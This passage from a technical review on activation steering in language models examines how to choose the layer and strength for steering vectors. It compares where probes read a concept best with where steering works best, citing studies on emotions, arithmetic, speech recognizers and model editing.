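Both scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over 100 questions. The search for each concept covered all layers and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, with a limit of 50 trials, and was repeated with three random seeds. After each trial, the search algorithm, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, compares the settings that have scored well with those that have scored badly and picks a new one similar to the good ones. On Gemma 3 27B, it needed about 15 trials on average to beat a grid of 39 settings, which covered every fifth layer at strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

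For some concepts, many neighbouring layers and strengths worked well, and even a coarse search quickly found a good setting. For others, a small change from the best layer or strength sharply reduced utility. Across three models and 20 concepts, the search took an average of 13.7 trials (spread 10.7) to reach 95% of the best utility it eventually found. A grid that tests every fifth layer is adequate when the range of good settings is broad, but can miss a narrow one.

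Robertson and colleagues connect the difficulty to how much a concept's direction changes between questions. They compare how closely activation differences agree within a single question and across all questions. If the agreement is much closer within a question, each question has its own direction, and the average vector is a compromise between them. This measure correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials needed and at −0.46 with the best utility found. These correlations are moderate, so the measure can help identify a difficult search but can't reliably predict its outcome.

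On this utility, a perfectly coherent reply with no trace of the concept scores 50, so the best result for "evil" in Gemma-2-2B, 55.3, is only slightly better than no effect. Multiplying the two scores and dividing by 100, as they did when comparing judges, would give such a reply zero. They also used the same 100 questions for the search and for the reported results, which makes the best values somewhat too high.

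### How much the best layer varies

The best settings that Robertson and colleagues found differ widely between concepts and models. Each cell gives the layer, followed by the strength:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 14, α = 1.5 | 31, α = 1.5 | 32, α = 2.0 |
| Humorous | 14, α = 1.5 | 28, α = 2.0 | 29, α = 2.5 |
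| Hedging | 25, α = 3.5 | 33, α = 3.5 | 44, α = 2.5 |
| Hallucinating | 15, α = 2.0 | 42, α = 3.0 | 29, α = 2.5 |
| Professional | 2, α = 3.0 | 49, α = 2.0 | 5, α = 1.0 |

Some of this variation comes from the entries averaging the activation differences in different ways, and some comes from chance, which decides the top layer when many neighboring layers score about the same. The early layers for "professional" are particularly doubtful, because chat models already write in a fairly professional tone and a setting that changes almost nothing can score above 90.

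Their results for references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-2-2B are better evidence that the layer matters. When they restricted the search to the layers that a shortcut had ranked highest, the best result was a utility of 46 to 48, at layer 13 or 20. A coherent reply that never mentions the bridge would score about the same. The unrestricted search reached 53 to 59 at layers 24 and 25. Someone who tested only layer 13 or 20 would have concluded that the concept couldn't be steered.

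Independent sweeps agree more closely when they use the same model. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested every layer of four models and found that steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5. The first three ranges are at about 0.35 to 0.52 of the model's depth, while the range for Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, is at 0.63 to 0.70. In Llama 2, survival instinct was easiest to steer at layer 11, sycophancy at layer 12 and the other five behaviours at layer 13. These differences are small enough that a researcher could start near another study's best layer for the same model, but the best layers vary too much between model families for one normalized depth to suit them all.

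Work on persona traits points to a similar region of Qwen2.5-7B. *PERSONA* (2026) tested vectors for ten personality traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, using a strength of 1.0. Layer 20 had the highest average and was best for eight of the ten traits. Because only every fifth layer was tested, a true peak at layer 18 or 19 would probably show up as layer 20, and the single strength may have favoured some layers. Robertson and colleagues cite the original persona-vector paper (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) as a precedent for testing layers at fixed intervals. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also uses layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, for its "stable and interpretable effects".

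*Steering at the Source* (2026) found a much sharper peak. It took persona vectors from the output of each attention unit and added them back at the same place. In Qwen, only layer 20 had a substantial effect, except for hallucination, where the effective layer was 19. In Llama, it was layer 14. Adding a vector to an attention unit's output is arithmetically the same as adding it to the residual stream just after that unit. The peak may therefore show where attention writes the trait into the stream, rather than the only place where steering the stream can change the output.

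Some studies still use the same layer for every concept. *Persona Matters* (2026) steers each model at about half its depth for all traits, because earlier work found middle layers most effective. In a 28-layer Qwen model, that is about layer 14, at least three layers before the range where the other studies found their peaks.

A sweep of every layer can also fail to find one where steering works. When Hundia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B on survival instinct in free text, its score barely changed at any layer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, which condense worked examples of a task into one vector, on up to 36 models. They tried every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and different numbers of attention heads for building the vector. The results varied greatly between models, and for several model families none of the steering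 methods in the study brought any improvement, even after extensive tuning. After such a wide search, a poorly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the failure, and the developer would do better to build a different vector or use another method.

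## What direct comparisons of the two layers have found

Only a few studies have measured both how well a concept can be read and how well it can be steered at each layer of the same model. Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, studying emotions in three models that take text, audio and images. They conclude that the layer where a probe reads an emotion best differs systematically from the layer where steering works best, and that choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a mistake. Their data support a weaker claim, and other comparisons give mixed results.

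### Emotions in three multimodal models

The models are Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. Each turns sounds and images into vectors that enter the same residual stream as text, so a probe can be used to detect joy in a sentence, a voice or a photograph. For each medium, Wang and colleagues collected 25 examples of each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness). Their probe curve shows how well probes trained on the audio or image examples identify the emotions in the text examples.

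To build a steering vector at each layer, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on neutral examples from the mean activation on examples of an emotion. They then removed the two directions in which that layer's activations varied most, to exclude variation common to all the examples. While the model answered neutral prompts, they added the vector, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. A separate emotion classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed the target emotion, and the steering effect is the average change in that probability.

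The Qwen sweep covered all 28 layers for joy, anger and sadness, using two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, for a total of 16,800 replies. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). The table gives the overall peaks for all three models, with normalized depth in brackets. The last column gives the effect of steering toward joy at four layers at once.

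| Model | Layers | Probe-best | Steer-best | Distance | Correlation of the curves | Joy, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 | +0.022 |

Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best before the model has settled on a word. They also argue that the best layer for steering falls within a narrow range of depths in every model, while the best layer for probing can be almost anywhere. They therefore recommend steering at a layer about 50% to 75% of the way through the model.

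### How much of the 26-fold gap comes from the layer

Their headline figure is that steering toward joy works about 26 times better in the middle-to-late layers than at the probe-best layer. It comes from a test on Qwen with 30 prompts:

| Steered layers | Change in joy | 95% confidence interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
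| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, which compares steering four layers with steering layer 27 alone. Steering layer 18 alone has about seven times the effect of steering layer 27 alone. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131 to the effect, and steering three more layers adds another 0.397, about three quarters of the total difference. In absolute terms, the number of steered layers therefore matters more than their position, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. To separate position from number, they would have needed to steer four late layers as well, or to steer layer 18 alone at a higher strength.

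Even the factor of seven is unreliable, because its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.05, which is well within its interval, the factor would be three. The interval for layer 18 includes zero, so these 30 prompts alone don't establish that steering there works. The full sweep is better evidence because it used 100 replies for each setting. The effect on joy again peaked at layer 18 and was near zero at the last three layers. We can therefore be fairly confident that steering toward joy in Qwen works better at layer 18 than at layer 27, but we can't say by what factor.

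At layer 27, the joy vector did no better than random vectors. Wang and colleagues also say this comparison rules out a poor steering direction as the cause of the failure, but a poor joy vector would give the same result. They could have tested whether the direction was the problem by adding the layer-18 vector at layer 27, much as Panickssery and colleagues moved their layer-13 vector to other layers of Llama 2.

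The layer comparison is mainly evidence about joy, because the results for anger and sadness are weaker. When GPT-5.5 scored replies to 150 prompts with four layers steered, the effect was +0.246 for joy, but only +0.024 for anger and +0.023 for sadness. Its scores for individual replies agreed well with the classifier's for joy (rank correlation 0.81) but poorly for anger (0.19).

### What the distance between the peaks can establish

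Before the sweep, Wang and colleagues decided to count reading and steering as dissociated if the two curves had a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. Qwen did not meet the correlation criterion, with correlations of 0.36 at the lower steering strength and 0.45 at the higher one. They then made the distance between the peaks their main criterion, and all three models met it. The correlation was also above 0.30 in the other two models.

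These positive correlations mean that steering tended to work better at layers where the probe was more accurate, even though the two peaked at different layers. Probe accuracy may therefore still help in choosing a layer. However, neighbouring layers have similar scores, so a correlation across 28 layers is less certain than one across 28 independent measurements.

The distance criterion is also easy to meet by chance. If both peaks fell on random layers, they would be at least five layers apart about 70% of the time in a 28-layer model, and slightly more often in the two models with more layers. All three models would meet the criterion about 40% of the time. A large distance is informative only if the data determine both peaks well.

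The probe's peak layer in Qwen is uncertain. The probe had already reached 95% of its highest accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering in the table. Its accuracy at layer 27 was therefore at most about 3 percentage points higher than at layer 20. That difference is smaller than the sampling error in each transfer score, so another set of texts might have put the peak near layer 20. The steering peak is more certain. Wang and colleagues place it at layer 18, 19 or 20, depending on the steering strength and the analysis.

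The flat part of the probe curve matters more for choosing a layer than the location of its peak. Probe accuracy was almost the same at layers 20 and 27, but steering worked much better around layer 20, so the probe curve did not show that layer 27 was a bad choice.

A text-trained probe might also have peaked at an earlier layer. An audio-trained probe tested on text measures how similarly the model represents emotion in the two media, and that similarity could keep growing in layers after the one where a text-trained probe stops improving.

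MiniCPM adds little evidence about where steering works. Steering four of its layers changed the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122. If steering has no real effect on a model, noise determines which layer appears best for steering. Wang and colleagues call MiniCPM a boundary case but still count its layer 19 as support for the shared band.

Without MiniCPM, the steer-best layer no longer looks more stable across models than the probe-best layer. In the other two models, the probe-best layers are at 0.81 and 1.00 of the depth, and the steer-best layers are further apart, at 0.48 and 0.74. Even with all three models, the steer-best layers could be close together by chance, since three randomly placed peaks would fall within a band as narrow as theirs about one time in six.

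Results for other concepts are also evidence against a single band of layers that works for every concept. Robertson and colleagues found that the best layers for references to the Golden Gate Bridge were near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and they conclude that the effective region depends strongly on the concept. Wang and colleagues report that the middle-to-late layers also beat the probe-best layer in a preliminary test on a safety task, but they treat this only as a sign that the finding may extend beyond emotions.

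### Accurate probes at layers where steering fails

Billa found a more extreme mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts with a single correct next token. The prompts covered arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. For each type, Billa chose one target answer, such as "November" for sequences. Billa then subtracted the mean activation on the other prompts from the mean activation on prompts with that answer, added the difference to the other prompts' activations, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

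A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five types of prompt, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering at the middle layer, 13, raised the target's probability by only 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four types. Steering at layer 23 or 24 raised it by 0.157 to 0.386 for every type except geography, which responded best at layer 22. Layer 13 is at 0.52 of the model's depth, inside the band that Wang and colleagues recommend, while the layers that worked are at 0.88 to 0.96.

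The probe's 93% accuracy is weak evidence that the early layers already represent the answer. Billa's description suggests that the probe separated prompts with the target answer from the rest. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so always guessing "other" would have been 97.7% accurate. The same guess would have been right 88% of the time for arithmetic and 90% for geography. A probe could also use cues in the prompt. If a list of months ends in "October", a probe can predict "November" before the model has computed the answer.

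This is better evidence that a nearly flat probe curve doesn't help in choosing a layer. Billa steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate and compared the effect with the best effect found at any layer. The table also includes this comparison for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni, using layers 27 and 18 from the 30-prompt test.

| Model and concept | Effect at probe-best layer | Best single-layer effect | Share kept |
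|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sequences | +0.004 | +0.350 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, joy | +0.021 | +0.152 | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B, geography | +0.034 | +0.084 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B, arithmetic | +0.113 | +0.130 | 87% |

The share of the peak steering effect that a layer keeps is more useful to a developer than the number of layers between the readability and steering peaks. If the steering curve is broad, a layer seven away from its peak may work almost as well, but if the curve is narrow, a layer two away may fail. The individual effects are still uncertain. For sequences at layer 24, Billa reports +0.350 in one comparison and +0.157 in another.

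Steering can work at early layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which encode a task, on 72 combinations of task and model. In a Llama base model, a function vector for naming a country's capital worked best when added very early, with 88% accuracy at layer 4. The logit lens ranked the right capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Billa's vectors pushed toward one particular answer, whereas the function vector specified the task and later layers computed the answer. A trained probe might well have detected the task at layer 4, so this result doesn't show that steering works at layers where nothing is readable.

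A failure at the probe-best layer can also come from the steering direction, so a comparison that changes both the layer and the direction can't show which caused the failure. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because probes for all its topics were close to their best accuracy there. Steering at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, while steering a range of layers did. But the paper steered along the probe's weights, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept is rarely the best for steering it. They compared a range of directions, from one adjusted for the spread within each class to the plain difference of means, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was.

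### Mixed results in speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, compared the two curves in three speech recognizers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Such systems make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. HuBERT, for example, had a word error rate of 12.0% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers. The researchers asked whether shifting the higher-error group's activations toward the lower-error group's would help.

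They trained probes for sex, age and accent on each model's 24 audio-processing layers and on the input to the first of them. They then steered at individual layers, using either the difference of means or the probe's weights, and measured the change in word errors. For four cases, they report how closely the ranking of layers by probe accuracy matched the ranking by steering benefit:

- For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation was 0.004 with the difference of means. The probe was most accurate at layer 9 and steering worked best at layer 23.
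- With the probe's weights as the vector, the correlation for sex in Whisper was −0.29, which could easily be due to chance.
- For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 with the difference of means. The peaks were at layers 13 and 12.
- For age in HuBERT on a second set of recordings, the correlation was 0.51 with the probe's weights.

Bourrel and colleagues conclude that a probe can narrow the search in some settings, but they find no general rule for choosing a layer. That fits the data, but the results for Whisper and HuBERT may differ partly because there was less to improve in Whisper. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and its largest reported improvements were about 0.24 points. With effects that small, noise could largely determine which layer appears best, and a correlation near zero would be unsurprising. HuBERT's error rates for teenagers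 and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points, so a real pattern across layers would have been easier to detect.

The best layer for probing also depended on the classification task. In HuBERT, a probe that distinguished teenagers from people in their forties worked best at layer 13, while one that distinguished five age groups worked best at layer 8. The best layer for steering was therefore either one or four layers away, depending on the probe.

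All the improvements were small. Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 settings, mostly ones that had looked promising in earlier sweeps, and only nine gave an improvement whose 95% interval excluded zero. The largest was 0.68 percentage points, on 36 recordings. They did not systematically use random vectors as controls, so some of the gains may not be specific to the speaker attribute.

Their experiment also differs from ordinary steering in that they read one property and wanted to change another. They read a speaker's age and wanted fewer transcription errors, whereas the developer reads cheerfulness and wants more of it. Steering greatly changed the attribute inside the model. In HuBERT, a probe at the next layer classified 18% of teenagers' recordings as coming from people in their forties before steering and 98% after, but the word error rate fell by only 0.44 points from 27.6%. In Wav2Vec2,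 steering men's recordings toward women raised the share classified as women's from 8% to almost 100%, and the error rate rose by 0.12 points. Steering can therefore succeed by the probe's standard without producing the wanted output. These results are weaker evidence about where to steer when the probe and the judge measure the same property.

### An older parallel from model editing

Researchers who edit facts in language models faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Model editing permanently changes a model's weights, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To choose which layer to edit, researchers used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer produce the answer, then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Unlike a probe, causal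 tracing changes the model's activations, which is one reason to expect it to be a better guide to where an edit will work.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew, and for each fact compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points.

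These figures need some care because average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including whether an edit carried over to rephrased questions and whether it left related facts alone. They also designed a task as close as possible to causal tracing, in which the edited model has to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variation, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results. They interpret this to mean that causal tracing finds where a model carries a fact, and that where to intervene to change the fact is a different question.

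Later studies broadly agree, though they are more favourable to causal tracing as a guide to the general region. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both kinds, the early-to-middle layers had the strongest tracing results and were also the best place to edit. The two ranges overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by testing them directly. This is compatible with the earlier result because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, and tracing can identify a good region on average without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

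Causal tracing may fail for individual facts partly because its results depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used it to locate the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and the result was layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. This is a single example, but it shows why tracing one prompt is a poor way to choose a layer.

The fact that steering works best at a layer also doesn't show that the model represents the concept most strongly there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) makes a similar point about attention heads. It describes an optimized edit to 16 heads that made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, but concludes that this success is not evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

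### Why neither coincidence nor separation is a safe assumption

Differences between models or methods can't explain all of the disagreement. In Gemma-2-2B, with a single method, steering at the layer where the probe did best achieved 87% of the best effect for arithmetic but 1% for sequences. A developer whose probe for cheerfulness peaks at layer 14 can't tell from the peak alone whether steering there will work. A gap between the two peaks in another model isn't a reason to avoid layer 14 either, since the peaks can be close together. Bourrel and colleagues found, for example, that the best place to steer age in HuBERT was among the layers around the probe's peak.

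None of these studies settles how often probing and steering peak at the same layer in ordinary text steering. A better test would build the probe and the steering vector from the same text examples, and score full replies for the concept the probe detects. It would resample the examples and prompts to estimate the range of layers where each peak could be, and report what share of the best steering effect remains at the probe-best layer. Researchers would also need to take the vector from the steer-best layer, scale it to the activations at the probe-best layer, and add it there. If that vector worked and the local one didn't, the problem would be the local vector rather than the layer.

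## Why a readable concept may not move the output

A probe's accuracy at a layer depends only on that layer's activations, while the effect of steering there depends on how all the later layers process the change. Training tends to link the two because it favors later layers that use helpful information, but probe accuracy and steering effect can still peak at different layers.

### What each measurement depends on

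Suppose the developer measures cheerfulness by the next token, as the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "dull". Call this difference m. For a given prompt, the layers after l compute m from h_l, so m is a function of h_l. When α is small, the effect of steering is approximately linear:

change in m ≈ α (v_l · g_l)

Here g_l is the gradient of m at layer l. Each of its entries states how much m rises when the matching entry of h_l rises by one unit. The chain rule gives the gradient at one layer from the gradient at the next:

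g_l = g_(l+1) + J_(l+1)ᵀ g_(l+1)

where J_(l+1) contains the derivatives of block l+1's output with respect to its input. The first term is the direct route along the residual stream, and the second is the change in what the next block writes. Working back from the output, the equation brings every block after l into g_l. If the developer steers several token positions, their effects add up.

The dot product is also a product of two lengths and an angle:

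v_l · g_l = ‖v_l‖ ‖g_l‖ cos(v_l, g_l)

Steering can therefore have little effect because the vector is short, because the output is insensitive to changes at that layer, or because the vector points in the wrong direction. The separability of the two classes along the same vector is

d′ = v_l · (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(v_lᵀ Σ v_l)

with the class means μ₁ and μ₀ and the average within-class covariance Σ, all measured at layer l. No later weights appear in this formula. If someone replaced all the blocks after l with random ones, d′ at layer l would stay the same, while g_l would change completely.

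A toy model shows how a concept can be readable from a part of the activation that does not affect the output. The activation has three coordinates, c, o and r, and the concept s is +1 for cheerful text and −1 for flat text. At an early layer, c is s plus noise with a spread of 0.5, while o and r are zero. The next block copies c into o, the only coordinate used to compute the output. A later block then takes a cleaner signal from earlier tokens and sets r, which no later step uses, to 3s plus independent noise, again with a spread of 0.5.

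| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (c, o, r) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 6) |
| Length of that vector | 2 | 6.63 |
| Spread within a class along it | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| d′ | 4 | 12.2 |
| Effect of a push of length 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

At the late layer, the difference of means scaled to length 1 is (0.30, 0.30, 0.90). Only its component along o, 0.30, affects the output. The 0.90 component along r makes the classes much easier to separate but does not help steering. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore select the late layer, although a push of fixed length would change the output more at the early one.

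The size of the drop depends on how the developer scales the vector. At α = 1, the raw difference of means raises o by 2 at both layers. If she scales it to 12% of the typical activation length, the effect is about 0.13 at the early layer and 0.12 at the late one, because r also makes the activation longer. Tripling d′ does not improve steering under any of these scalings.

The toy model also has a coordinate, c, that is equally readable at both layers, with a d′ of 4 by itself. A push along c changes the output by the push's full length if applied before the copying block, but has no effect on the output if applied after it.

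### Later layers may not use the information

Something like the coordinate r also occurs in real models. A model may represent the tone of a text for some other task without using that representation to choose the tone of its reply. In Bourrel and colleagues' experiment with HuBERT, which looks like such a case, steering changed the age that a probe read from the activations but hardly changed the transcription errors.

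Whether later layers use a concept can also depend on the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker steered Gemma-3-12B toward truthfulness and measured the change in the log-likelihood margin between a question's true answer and its best false answer. Steering with the difference-of-means vector widened the margin by 0.56 when the prompt began with an instruction, but by only 0.19 in a control without the instruction. The best probe's AUROC was 0.968 in both cases, and the texts used to compute the vectors differed only in a line break. In the other two models, the effect fell much less without the instruction, from 0.33 to 0.25 and from 0.60 to 0.51.

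Some of the drop in Gemma came from the choice of vector. Without the instruction, steering along a direction between the best probe and the difference of means still widened the margin by 0.39. This was much less than steering had achieved with the instruction, although truthfulness was just as readable without it.

Researchers can find out which parts of a model use a steering vector by feeding the vector to one part at a time. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this with vectors they had trained to improve a model's answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added a vector just before the last block, so only that block could process it. The block has attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token position separately. In each head, query and key projections determine which positions the head reads, and a value projection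 determines what it copies from them.

Adding the vector to any single query or key projection had little effect. When the vector skipped attention and entered only the MLP and the direct route to the output, it kept over half of its accuracy gain. Also adding it to the value projection of one particular head recovered the rest, while the other value projections made little difference. The vector therefore worked through a small part of the block. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the remainder.

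A vector outside the directions these parts read can affect the output only by the direct route. A probe may still read the concept very well along that vector, because a probe can use any direction in the stream.

### The direction may not yet suit the output

A model can also represent a concept that it will use, but in a form that doesn't yet favour the right words. Billa compared two ways of reading the answers to arithmetic prompts from activations in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens applied the model's output matrix directly to the activation. The other method first passed the activation through a small trained network, which could correct its form, and then applied the same matrix. At layer 18, the corrected reading gave the right digit for 88.0% of prompts and the logit lens for none. At layer 23, the figures were 88.6% and 68.6%.

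The corrected reading barely improved between these layers, so the main change seems to be in the form of the answer. However, the correcting network was nonlinear and had about 2.4 million weights, so it may have worked out some sums itself from the numbers in the prompt. The reading could therefore overstate how much of the calculation the model had done.

The steering vector itself can be tested in a similar way. Billa projects it through the model's final steps:

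C(v_l) = W_U · Norm(v_l)

The projection gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the wanted token has a high score, adding the vector should make that token more likely. Across 26 or 27 concepts, the wanted token's score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.78 in Qwen-1.5B and 0.84 in Pythia-2.8B. These correlations are across concepts, so they aren't evidence that the projection can be used to find the best layer for a given concept.

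Seven of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, give a sense of the range:

| Concept | Rank of the wanted token | Length of the vector | Rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 3 | 112.5 | +0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 1 | 132.8 | +0.167 |
| Solid or liquid | 1 | 117.2 | +0.146 |
| Mammal or bird | 8 | 57.8 | +0.132 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | 38.4 | +0.050 |
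| Even or odd | 15,198 | 13.9 | +0.006 |
| Natural or artificial | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

Billa attributes the failure for even and odd numbers to poor alignment with the word "odd". Another possible cause is vector length, because Billa added each difference of means at its raw length, and the two vectors that failed were by far the shortest in the table. This problem doesn't show up in the projection because normalization removes the vector's length. The vector for singular and plural ranked its target first in the whole vocabulary, yet had only about a third of the effect of the two longer vectors in the table that did the same. Length isn't the whole explanation, since a vector of length 97.1 for day and night also ranked its target first but raised its probability by only 0.064. Scaling all the vectors to the same fraction of the activation's length would show how much of the correlation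 is due to alignment.

A more basic limitation is that the projection ignores every layer between the intervention and the output. This amounts to setting all the later J matrices in the gradient to zero and keeping only the direct route. It gives the wrong answer for the toy's early layer. The vector there lies entirely along c, which doesn't directly affect the output, so its projection is zero. But a push of length 1 along the vector has an effect of 1, because the next block copies it into o.

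No blocks remain after the last layer, so the projection should be a good guide there, and Sinii and colleagues found that it was. The vector they trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was most similar to the output row for "To", with a cosine of 0.37, and it mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt, without steering, raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

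Vectors trained at earlier layers of the same model reached the output differently. As the change from an early vector passed through the network, it became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at the layers it reached. However, the later blocks turned these quite different vectors into similar changes by the end of the network. The average changes from steering at any layer except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the effect of the last-layer vector.

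A poor projection at an early layer is therefore a weak reason to reject that layer, because it rules out only the direct route. In Billa's tests at the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the later blocks evidently didn't provide another route, either because the vector didn't affect them or because they cancelled it. The projection can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### The next token may already be settled

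Wang and colleagues explain the failure of late steering by timing. They used the logit lens to follow the word for an emotion through Qwen2.5-Omni, with 30 prompts for each of joy, anger and sadness. Up to layer 22, the word's median rank was around 10,000. At layer 23, it jumped to first or second place. They compared this with the layer where steering worked best and the layer where the probe reached 95% of its highest accuracy:

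| Event in Qwen2.5-Omni | Layer |
|---|---|
| Steering effect peaks | 19 |
| Probe accuracy saturates | 20 |
| Emotion word enters the top 50 tokens | 23 |

On this account, steering works best when the representation is stable but the model hasn't yet committed to a word, and layer 27, where the probe is most accurate, is too late to steer well. Before the analysis, the researchers listed both orders of saturation and commitment as hypotheses, and saturation came first by three layers. They also predicted that the steering peak would be within four layers of commitment, and it was exactly four layers away.

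It is uncertain whether saturation or the steering peak comes first, because the peak moved between layers 18 and 20 depending on the steering strength, and a threshold other than 95% would move the saturation layer. The gap between the steering peak and layer 23 is larger, but it comes from a single model. The order of events also doesn't establish their cause, and steering might peak around layer 19 for another reason.

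Arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B is a counterexample to the general claim. At layer 23, the logit lens already ranked the correct digit first for more than two thirds of the prompts, so by the same standard the model had mostly committed to its answer. Yet Billa found steering toward "9" most effective at this layer. However, Billa scored one token, whereas Wang and colleagues scored the emotion of replies of up to 80 tokens.

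That difference suggests a simpler reason for weak late steering. Attention heads at later positions can read a change made in the middle of the network, so the change can influence the rest of the reply directly. No attention head reads a change made after the last block, so it can affect the rest of the reply only by changing which token the model picks. The model then processes that token from the first layer. A late change can therefore redirect a one-word answer but still be a poor way to set the tone of a paragraph.

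Steering at the last layer can also change the output. Adding the output row for "happy" to the final activation raises the score of "happy" almost by construction. Sinii and colleagues closed over half of the gap between the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the fully fine-tuned one with their vector at the last layer. The joy vector failed at layer 27 because that vector, at the strength used, did too little to favour joyful words.

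An output can also be "settled" because one token's lead is too large for the push to overturn. When only two tokens compete, lowering one token's score (its logit) by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27% if the two are tied, but only from 99% to 97% if it is far ahead. The lead is in the final scores, so it matters at whichever layer the developer steers.

Sadeghi and Becker found a clear example when they steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions, hoping to replace wrong answers with "I don't know". They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. With the same vector, layer and strength, steering raised the share of abstentions as follows:

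| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +44 points | +5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 points | +2 points |

A random vector with the same side effect on neutral text raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect in the first two models came from answers that even a random change to the activations could alter. The layer was the same across the columns, so depth can't explain the difference between them. A developer who tested only confident errors might have blamed the layer for a failure that depended on the prompts.

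### A formula for readability and remaining depth

To predict the best layer, Wang and colleagues combine the probe's accuracy with the number of layers still to come:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L_max − l − τ)

The first factor is zero until probe accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second falls with depth and reaches zero when only τ layers remain before the last layer, L_max. The idea is that steering works only if the concept is already represented and enough computation remains to amplify the change.

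They chose θ and τ separately for each model:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

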